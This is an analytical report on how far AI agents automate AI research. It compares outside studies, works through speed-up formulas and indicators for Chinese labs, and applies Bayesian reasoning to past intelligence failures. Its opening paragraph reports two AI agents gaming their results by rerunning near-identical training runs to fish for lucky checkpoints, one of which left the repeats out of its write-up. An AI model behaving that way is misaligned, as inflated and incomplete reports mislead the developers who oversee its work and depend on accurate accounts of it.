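Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. A developer that used such agents would have to pay people to check everything, which would use up some of the time saved.

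Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Engineering is therefore not fully automated either, at least where a method works only if the details are right.

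*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used human judges instead of a score. The team took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works on tables can detect data unlike its training data. An agent running on Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and extra money for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

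They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents handled the engineering much better than expected. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged crashed machines and produced complete papers, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the original authors'.

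The agents were bad at deciding what to do next. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, presented the failures as findings, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

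Two papers are a small sample. The graders may also have been biased, because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. But the faults they described are so basic that bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, which suggests that research taste might improve quickly. If the reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train models on their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot show whether the reviewers can tell the difference, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times.

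### Why the results point in different directions

The main difference is whether a computer can score the work. METR's tasks, Anthropic's training task and apparently its safety project are all scored automatically, and models do very well on them. Kirgis and colleagues removed the score, and the agents failed. Epoch AI's test falls in between because it had a score but required a new idea. So a model's good results on scored tasks are strong evidence of engineering ability but much weaker evidence of research taste.

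The results also depend on what the models are compared with. Anthropic compared its models with two people who had about a week. Epoch AI used SDPO, a successful published method, and researchers mostly publish ideas that worked. Many human researchers would also fail to match SDPO on their first attempt.

Companies also have much larger computing budgets than Epoch AI. A cluster of 37,000 chips, enough for the large training run discussed earlier, uses 3,000 chip-hours in five minutes. Companies can therefore let their agents try far more ideas, and their staff can pick out the few that worked. OpenAI said in July that Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. That claim is consistent with Sol's failure to invent anything by itself, because people chose the project and AI did much of the labour.

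Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of test better reflects the work that matters most. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. If most progress comes from thousands of small, measurable improvements, agents that fail their test could still do most of the development work.

### How much faster would research go?

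Let f be the share of research work that AI has taken over, and s the number of times faster AI does that share. The whole process then speeds up by

> 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

The first term in the bracket is the time people still need, and the second is the time AI needs. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine.

| Share automated (f) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
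|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Faster AI hardly helps in the top row, because people still need half of the original time, but it helps greatly when 99% of the work is automated. A developer could therefore automate one task after another for years with modest results, then speed up sharply when AI took over the last few.

The share f is measured by how much time the work took before AI, and it is easy to confuse with other percentages. Suppose writing code took 40% of a researcher's week, and AI now writes all the code instantly. Then f is 40%, and the researcher is about 1.7 times as fast. The company could truthfully announce that AI writes 100% of its code, and a reader who mistook that figure for f would expect a much larger speedup.

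*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), suggests that governments should rethink their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. By the formula, automating exactly 50% could at most double the speed of research, but the threshold still makes sense as a warning because the large gains begin soon after it. According to IFP, a simple METR model has AI automating over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as the date for full automation.

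### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats research as labour alone, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a week, AI that proposes 1,000 won't help unless it also picks better ones or finds smaller experiments that answer the same question. Research taste can partly make up for a shortage of compute, so it is especially valuable to developers with few chips, including many Chinese ones.

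Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a way to estimate the effect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding better algorithms:

> rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, four times the labour then only doubles the rate. Better algorithms are only part of overall progress, because developers also keep increasing the compute they use for training, and AI research does not speed up that increase. The next table applies Cotra's reasoning to the figures above, with AI ten times as fast as people. It assumes that better algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of overall progress, which is roughly what her figures imply.

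| Share automated | Speed-up in labour | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.6–1.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 3.0 | 2.0–2.4 |

Even with 99% of the work automated, overall progress would only about double. This result depends heavily on the assumed square root. If experiments are a hard limit, extra labour adds almost nothing. If AI can learn as much from small experiments as people learn from large ones, the figures in the last column are too low.

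Ideas also get harder to find because researchers take the easy improvements first, and faster research uses those up sooner. Developers used to keep pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would initially require a labour speed-up of four to nine times. After several months of faster progress, she thinks the speed-up would have to be about ten times, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which agrees with her estimate but has the usual weakness of self-reports.

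### Sharp acceleration or the same pace

Cotra was working backwards from a real claim. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the fullest outside study of the question, a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

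The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's index of general capability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 scores on it had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level.

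People who expect sharp acceleration think the gains will compound, since better models speed up the research that produces better models. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

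Others think automation may do no more than sustain the present pace, by replacing the growth in staff and chips that has kept progress going until now. IFP considers this possible and adds that developers might run short of data, or that gains in subjects with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. It also notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

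Unreleased models may explain why Epoch AI and METR disagree. Mowshowitz argues that results from public models alone appear to show a single jump at Mythos followed by ordinary progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. If he is right, anyone who relied on released models would have missed the acceleration.

The disagreement about the future pace of AI progress is over how much each generation of models speeds up research and how much more work the next generation requires. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research. If the next generation requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three-quarters as long to develop, and the one after that takes even less time. If it requires three times as much work, it takes longer to develop than the last one did, despite the automation. If it requires exactly twice as much,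 the pace stays the same. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to tell which case applies, and one year of fast progress at one company would not be enough evidence.

The formula is also a reason to be cautious about the doubling itself, because it implies that a tenfold speed-up in labour requires AI to have taken over at least 90% of the old work. Yet METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Both findings could be right if those parts take up little of the researchers' time, or if compute limits research less than Cotra assumes. Alternatively, the true acceleration may be smaller than a doubling, because the index mostly measures well-specified tasks, which models do best.

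### What Anthropic knows about its own speed-up

Sarma and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to track automation, and that outsiders' inferences from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Anthropic has tried harder than most to track it, partly because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

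In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

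In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already met it. Anthropic has reasons to overstate or understate its progress, since fast progress attracts investors and crossing a safety threshold attracts regulators. Google has its own thresholds for automated and accelerated AI research, and according to FutureSearch it lists both as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon.

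Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and the figure is 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Researchers inside METR and Anthropic disagreed even though they had seen the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to put it together.

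## What outsiders can see of automated AI research in China

METR could not determine how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, even with access to the company's internal data. As far as public sources show, no Chinese developer has given outsiders similar access. Analysts have to work from speeches, product announcements and papers, which often mix measured results with companies' guesses about themselves.

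### What Chinese developers have said and measured

In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She saw "an implementable and actionable path" to it, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). The same month, MiniMax announced M2.7, which it called its first model to participate deeply in its own evolution. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), also from March, describes a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes in which AI designs and tests improvements to AI. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). CNA's *Chinese researchers map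 out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reports that they came from leading universities and technology companies and called their report "The Last AI Built by Humans".

| Project | Measured result | Estimate or ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | None in the reported remarks | A path to self-evolution |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Medals in 66.6% of attempts at small machine-learning competitions; a 30% gain on internal tests | 30–50% of one team's workflow; eventually "full autonomy" |
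| ASI-Evolve | 105 model designs that beat a human-made one; better training data and algorithms, all at small scale | AI that speeds up AI development as a whole |
| Five-level plan | None in the press accounts | AI that builds its successors |

Luo was speaking to policymakers and investors, so she had reason to sound optimistic. Her remarks are decent evidence of Xiaomi's goals but almost no evidence of its capabilities. The same is true of the five-level plan, though its list of names would help anyone tracking who works on the subject.

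MiniMax gave more detail. In its reinforcement learning team, a researcher discusses an idea with an agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares data, launches and monitors the experiment, reads the logs and fixes the code. People still choose the questions and make critical decisions. MiniMax wrote that M2.7 "is capable of handling" 30–50% of this workflow, which may not mean that it does so every day. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) described this as a share of the workload in certain scenarios. The company did not say whether it counted hours, steps or tasks.

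Even if the figure is accurate, automating 30–50% of the work would make a team at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If chips matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, the team would find better algorithms only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Similar claims are also now common in product launches. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had made much the same claim about GPT-5.3 Codex.

MiniMax's 30% gain came from a run of more than 100 rounds without human help. In each round, M2.7 analyzed failures, changed the agent scaffold around a model, reran the tests, and used the results to decide whether to keep or reverse the change. It found better sampling settings, wrote clearer working instructions and added a check for endless loops. These are useful engineering improvements, but they did not change the model's weights. If the 30% figure comes from the same tests used to choose the changes,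 some of the gain may be luck. MiniMax does not mention a separate test set.

The competition result is easier to trust, because OpenAI published the benchmark and others can run it. M2.7 made three 24-hour attempts at each of 22 competitions that need only one modest chip. Its average medal rate of 66.6% matched Gemini 3.1 and trailed GPT-5.4 (71.2%) and Opus 4.6 (75.7%). Over 66 entries, Opus 4.6's lead over M2.7 is about six medals. But a computer scores these competitions, so they test engineering much more than research taste.

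### How good the evidence for self-improvement is

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. Most research on it, in China and elsewhere, demonstrates only the first half. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies in which researchers described their own systems as recursively self-improving. The researchers tested the final system on tasks they had not used to select changes in 60% of the studies, and tested the results of at least two repeats of the whole process in 22%.

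Twenty-six of the studies claimed that their procedure for making improvements had itself improved. Checking this requires giving the old and new procedures the same starting system and budget, then seeing which produces the better successor. Only four of the 26 did this, and MiniMax reports no such comparison for M2.7.

Two Chinese reviews reached similar conclusions. Zhao Zhimin's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) found that closed loops now work within fixed limits, but that no public evidence shows an improved system becoming better at making further improvements. One of Zhao's examples is AgentX, a system at the video company Kuaishou whose agents propose changes, write the code and take part in live tests comparing the new version with the old. Wang Lingyi's *递归自我改进* (2026) surveyed the field up to 21 November and also judged that nobody had closed the full loop.

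ASI-Evolve is the most useful Chinese project for an outside analyst because its developers published their method, results and code. In each round, the system looks up human knowledge and its own past results, writes a new program, runs it, and records a short analysis for later rounds. Its largest task was to improve on DeltaNet, a human design that lets models process long texts efficiently. For this task, the system started with about 150 notes taken from 100 papers and ran for 1,773 rounds.

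The best new design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, almost three times the gain of Mamba2, a recent human design. But most of that advantage came from the ten benchmarks that had guided the search, on which the new design gained 1.52 points. It gained only 0.25 points on six other benchmarks.

ASI-Evolve did better on the other two tasks. Models trained on text it had cleaned scored 3.96 points higher than models trained on the raw text, and 1.71 points higher than models trained on the best human-made dataset in the comparison. One of its new reinforcement learning algorithms raised the score on a mathematics test from 67.5 to 80.

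All of this happened at small scale. The largest models that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch had 3 billion parameters, whereas Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to the release page on Kimi's website. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, their largest run took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one eleven-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run. Some improvements found in small models disappear in large ones, and a university group can't afford the large training runs needed to find out which.

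People also chose the three problems, the designs to beat and the scoring. Xu and colleagues classed only 6.6% of the 105 successful designs as novel. The rest built on the human papers or on the system's own earlier trials. ASI-Evolve is therefore good evidence that AI can search for improvements at length, but weak evidence that it has research taste. The improvements also did not go back into the model that proposed them, so the model stayed the same from round to round and only its memory grew.

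ASI-Evolve also shows how little one can infer about a company from its models. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues ran the system on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and both reached similar scores on a geometry puzzle. They tested the new training algorithms on another Qwen model. Alibaba's models can evidently take part in automated research, but outsiders can't infer from this how Alibaba does its own.

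A small team can also build a model for AI research. In August, the company 衔远科技 and Tsinghua University released one with 35 billion parameters. 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026) names the project's leaders as a fourth-year undergraduate and a third-year doctoral student. An analyst who followed only famous researchers would have missed them.

### Six indicators

In its report on Kimi K3, Moonshot says it created 51,219,741 sandboxes, or isolated temporary computers for agents, with about 1.5 million different software set-ups. 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, explains that a sandbox may spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model's next instruction. The report is evidence that Moonshot can run agents on a huge scale, which automated research would require, but it doesn't show agents doing research, because the sandboxes were mostly used to train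 and test K3.

An analyst should therefore decide in advance what each number would mean. These six indicators cover the labour, the chips and the results.

| Indicator | What it would show | Who can see it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code and experiments done by AI | How much research labour AI has taken over | The developer, or a spy or intercept inside it | Loose counting; simple code that took people little time |
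| Compute given to AI-designed experiments | Whether managers trust AI's ideas enough to spend scarce chips on them | The developer | Routine automatic tuning; ideas that people had already chosen |
| Number and length of agent runs | How much work agents do and how long they work alone | The developer; a US company if the agents use its model | Training, testing or customers' agents; repeated failures |
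| Research staff numbers | Faster progress without more people suggests AI labour | Partly public, through job advertisements and lists of authors | Money trouble, staff leaving, more chips |
| Pace of releases | A shorter research cycle | Everyone | Smaller updates, competition, release of models held back earlier |
| Jumps in efficiency | Better algorithms, found faster | The developer; testers partly, through speed and price | Copied methods, distillation, newer chips, prices below cost |

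The first three indicators are the most informative, but outsiders usually can't see them. Sarma and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their April 2026 forecasting report, which gives experiment throughput, failure patterns and the share of code or experiment design written by agents as examples of informative but proprietary measures. They were thinking mainly of developers that might one day share such data with regulators. A Chinese developer has no reason to share it with Washington, so US intelligence would have to collect it secretly.

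How a laboratory's agents handle failed jobs deserves more attention than it usually gets. If they used to wait for help and now work out what went wrong and try something else, people have less left to do. A doubling in the number of experiments they run is weaker evidence, because the laboratory may simply have bought more chips. Sarma and colleagues also suggest recording which kinds of research problem a developer hands to agents. A change from fixing crashes to finding out why a model is bad at long proofs would mean more than a rise from 80% to 95% in the share of code that agents write.

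The compute indicator is hard to interpret. Wang cites a study in which checking the results accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. A laboratory could therefore devote many chips to agents but use most of them to check the agents' results.

Release dates are the easiest public indicator to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) reports that Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 and followed it with new versions in April, June and August. That is fast, but the interval between releases stayed at about two months. GLM-5.3 had the same base model as its predecessor, so some of these releases needed far less work than others. Release dates do not show how much work went into a release or who did it.

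A developer with good research agents might stop hiring engineers, or might hire more because each one gets more done. Staff numbers are therefore useful mainly alongside a measure of output, for instance if a team of 200 kept pace for a year with rivals that had doubled their staff.

### Why the gap between models does not settle it

In March, MiniMax's M2.7 and Zhipu's GLM-5 both scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro scored 49, according to Caixin Global (2026). MiniMax says its model helped develop itself. An outsider could not confirm or refute that from the three scores, because models developed in different ways could get the same score.

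A released model can make its developer's research capacity look worse than it is, because the developer may be holding back a better model or using someone else's for research, as Xu and colleagues did for part of their work. A Chinese company whose own model is six months behind could run its research agents on a current US model, through a proxy if necessary, and get nearly the same engineering help as US researchers.

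If a Chinese developer ran its research agents on a US company's model, some of the evidence would be in the United States. Each agent request would pass through the company's servers, and thousands of long sessions spent on training code would look different from ordinary use. Fake accounts could hide who was behind the sessions, but this is the only situation where Americans might see agent runs without a source in China. A developer that wanted to avoid detection this way would use its own model or a downloaded Chinese one.

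A released model can also make its developer look more skilled than it is if the model was distilled from a better US one. Using published methods has the same effect, since a company can adopt a new training algorithm within weeks of reading about it without having the skill to find the next one.

A shortage of compute can limit how many experiments good research agents run. *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击* (许, 2026) reports that on 19 July 2026, three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked computing power. It promised to use its existing capacity for current subscribers while it expanded. A company that turns away paying customers probably doesn't have many spare chips for experiments, but Moonshot may instead have turned them away to keep chips it had set aside for research.

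The best Chinese models look close to the American ones in engineering skill. *InfraDev* (2026) describes a test of six coding agents on the software that AI developers use to train and run models. GPT-6 Sol did best on training tasks, while Kimi K3 and Tencent's HY4 preview tied for first on reinforcement learning tasks. The percentages are consistent with only seven reinforcement learning tasks, so one task could have changed the order. Every model passed at least 74% of the individual checks, but none fully completed more than 38.9% of the tasks. This gap matters because one wrong detail can ruin a training run in a real laboratory.

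Research taste seems to be weaker in agents, whichever country they come from. AI4AI-Bench, from the Chinese company Einsia AI, tests whether agents can design better AI instead of just tuning it. The strongest system scored only 0.16, according to 机器之心's *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026). Zhao adds that most agents did not change the core learning algorithm. If Chinese laboratories depend on agents like these, people will still supply most of the ideas, and how good those people are will matter more than a few months' difference between models.

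To estimate research capacity from a model gap, an analyst needs at least three more facts, none of which is in the released weights: which models the researchers use, how many chips they have for experiments, and who chooses the experiments.

### Two laboratories with the same model

Imagine two Chinese laboratories that release models on the same day. The models get identical scores on every test and are six months behind the best US model. Both laboratories have the same number of chips for experiments. AI does research work ten times as fast as people would at both, but it does 90% of the work at Lab A and 20% at Lab B. Lab A automated its research only recently, so people still did most of the work on its new model.

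Even a perfect test of AI research ability would give both models the same score on the first day, because the difference is in how the laboratories use them.

By the formulas in the previous section, Lab A's research labour is 5.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and Lab B's is 1.2 times as fast. With the chips fixed, Lab A's overall progress is about 1.75 times the old pace, and Lab B's is about 1.06 times. If each releases its improvements immediately, its gap with the US leader after t months is

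> gap = 6 + t × (1 − laboratory's speed / US leader's speed)

The gap depends heavily on how fast the US leader is moving. The table shows the gap if the leader moves at the old pace and at 1.9 times that pace, the rate METR found on Anthropic's index.

| US leader's pace | Laboratory | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Lab A | 3.8 months | 3 months ahead |
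| Old pace | Lab B | 5.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | Lab A | 6.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | Lab B | 7.3 months | 11.3 months |

After three months, the two laboratories are only one or two months apart. The measured gap for a single model, GLM-5.2, ranged from 3.4 to 6.7 months depending on the test, so a difference that small would be too small to detect reliably. The real difference would probably be even smaller, because a new method often has to wait for the next big training run. After a year, the laboratories are four to eight months apart, which good tests should detect.

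In the lower half of the table, where the US leader has also sped up, the heavily automated laboratory, Lab A, stays about six or seven months behind all year. An analyst who watched only the gap would report that little had changed at Lab A, even though it had nearly doubled its pace. Anyone using the gap as an indicator therefore also has to measure the US leader's speed, counting its unreleased models.

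Other observations could separate the laboratories sooner.

| Observation | Lab A | Lab B | When it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal logs of who designs and launches experiments | Mostly agents | Mostly people | Within days of obtaining them |
| Staff accounts of a normal week | Choosing questions and checking results | Writing code and watching jobs | Within weeks |
| Use of US models, if any | Long sessions at all hours | Shorter sessions, mostly in working hours | Within weeks, if the US company looks |
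| Job advertisements | More posts for checking results, fewer for running experiments | Little change | Within three months, but weak |
| Technical report on the next model | May describe research agents | May make the same claims | About three months, but weak |
| Gap with the US leader | Narrows, or holds while the leader speeds up | Holds or widens | About a year |
| Compute needed for a given score | Falls quickly | Falls at the usual rate | About a year, if the amount of compute is known |

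The only evidence that works well within three months comes from inside one of the laboratories or from a US company's records. Public signs available that soon are weak, partly because Lab B can imitate them, for instance by announcing how much of its code AI writes.

Waiting a year would not guarantee an answer, because the example gives both laboratories the same chips, and Lab A might have fewer. Under the square-root assumption, progress depends on effective labour multiplied by experiment compute. Lab A has a little over four times as much effective labour as Lab B, so if it had less than a quarter of Lab B's chips for experiments, its automation would bring no visible lead. Poor research taste could have the same effect, since an agent that wastes three experiments in four effectively has a quarter of the chips.

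Outsiders could also make the opposite mistake and attribute Lab B's progress to research agents it did not have. Lab B might have pulled ahead during the year by renting a large cluster in Malaysia or by adopting a method a US company had just published. Before crediting research agents, an analyst would have to check how much compute Lab B had gained and whether its new methods had already appeared elsewhere.

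Lab A could also keep its public record looking like Lab B's for as long as it liked by releasing only what Lab B could have made.

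## Weighing the evidence, and how past estimates went wrong

An analyst trying to tell Lab A from Lab B will usually have a few weak signs and no proof. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much each sign should change the analyst's judgement.

### Updating on weak signs

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a Chinese developer has largely automated its research. The analyst notices one of the indicators, such as a burst of job advertisements for people to check agents' results. Assume developers show this sign 80% of the time if they have automated their research and 40% if they have not. In 1,000 such cases, 100 developers would have automated their research, and 80 of them would show the sign. Of the other 900, 360 would show it too. Only 80 of the 440 developers with the sign, or 18%, would have automated their research.

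Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step:

> odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the developer has automated ÷ chance if it has not)

The sign is twice as likely from an automated developer, so the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9.

Finding nothing is also evidence, but it is weak if the search would usually miss a real programme. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypothetical developers have automated their AI research, and spies and intercepts would reveal an automated programme 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, 70 automated developers and 900 others remain possible, so the chance of automation falls only from 10% to about 7%. A search that caught 90% of programmes would have lowered it to about 1%.

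| Evidence | Cases that fit, out of 1,000 | Automated | Chance | Official term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | very unlikely |
| One sign | 440 | 80 | 18% | very unlikely |
| A search that finds nothing | 970 | 70 | 7% | very unlikely |
| One sign and an empty search | 416 | 56 | 13% | very unlikely |
| Two independent signs | 208 | 64 | 31% | unlikely |
| Three independent signs | 109 | 51 | 47% | roughly even chance |

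The first four rows all get the same official term. A president who read "very unlikely" in January and again in June would not know that the chance had risen from 7% to 18%, which could matter for a decision. For example, a precaution that costs an eighth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 12.5%, so it makes sense at 18% but not at 7% or 10%. Conversely, a move from 19% to 21% would change the official term even though the chance had barely risen. Analysts could avoid both problems by printing the current and previous percentages beside the term.

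A number can also look more exact than the evidence behind it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them overconfident in much the same way as the general public, though two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* warns that methods meant to eliminate uncertainty can make estimates less accurate and less clear. A range, such as 10–25%, would be better than a vaguer word.

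The last two rows of the table assume that the signs are independent. Suppose a company decides to advertise itself as a leader in automated research. It might make the claim in a technical report, repeat it to journalists and write its job advertisements to match. An analyst who counted these as three signs would arrive at 47%, but they are only one sign, so the right figure is still 18%. This error would move the official judgement from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance".

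US agencies made this mistake before the Iraq war. They circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories that came from a single Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up.

How often developers show the sign when they have not automated is the least certain number in the example, and it matters most. One sign would raise the chance to 47% if that rate were 10% instead of 40%, but only to 13% if it were 60%. Nobody has measured this rate for any of the indicators. Analysts could roughly estimate it by checking how often American developers with little automation show the same signs.

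False alarms matter just as much in a secret search. If the agencies wrongly reported a secret programme at 5% of the 900 ordinary developers, they would flag 45 of them, along with 30 of the automated ones. Only 40% of their reports would then be correct.

### Five past estimates

The table below lists five well-known cases. "Too low" means that analysts underestimated the rival.

| Subject | Estimate | What was true | Error | Main causes |
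|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | June 1942: bombs could fall on the US in 1943 | No working reactor by May 1945 | Too high | Judging others by oneself; missing access |
| Soviet atomic bomb | July 1948: most probably mid-1953 | Tested on 29 August 1949 | Too low | Judging others by oneself; missing access; political pressure |
| Soviet long-range missiles | December 1957: up to 500 by mid-1961 | Four in 1961 | Too high | Missing access; worst-case assumptions |
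| Soviet biological weapons | 1986: an illegal programme exists | Nearly 50 disguised institutes and plants, plus five military sites | Too low on scale | Deception; missing access |
| Iraqi weapons | October 2002: programmes continue | No such programmes found | Too high | Deception; missing access; perhaps political pressure |

**The German bomb.** The 1942 warning came from Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the American bomb. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He reasoned that the Germans were just as clever as the Americans and had started earlier. The warning also supported his case for speeding up his own project. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would cost too much to be a priority.

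By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no progress. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while other possibilities remained. Joshua Rovner notes in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* that Groves and others took the lack of evidence as a sign of German secrecy. When German physicists published work on subjects that the Americans censored, US officials assumed it was a trick. By Bayes' rule, silence and openness cannot both be evidence of a secret programme, because if one raises the probability of such a programme, the other must lower it.

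The Allies settled the question of how close Germany was to an atomic bomb by gaining direct access to its program. In November 1944, American investigators following the invading armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were still at the research stage. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the last fears of a German bomb ended only in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium.

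US intelligence forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate with further study. In October 1946, the CIA's predecessor expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date. CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 forecast on 20 September, three weeks after the test, because they either did not know that other parts of the government had detected it or were too cut off from that work to take it into account. Burr (2009) attributes the mistake to how little contact the analysts had with scientific intelligence.

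*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how analysts based their estimates of the Soviet schedule on the American project's. They underestimated how much the Soviets would be helped by spies, captured German scientists, published information, and knowing that a bomb would work. They also knew that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium ore, and trusted export controls to keep it short of equipment.

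The analysts had good evidence against this view. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. That June the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but they dismissed the idea because known Soviet ore reserves could not supply two such reactors. The Soviets were also mining uranium in the Urals, which Western analysts did not know about. The analysts had treated their estimate of Soviet ore as certain, so no evidence against it could change their minds.

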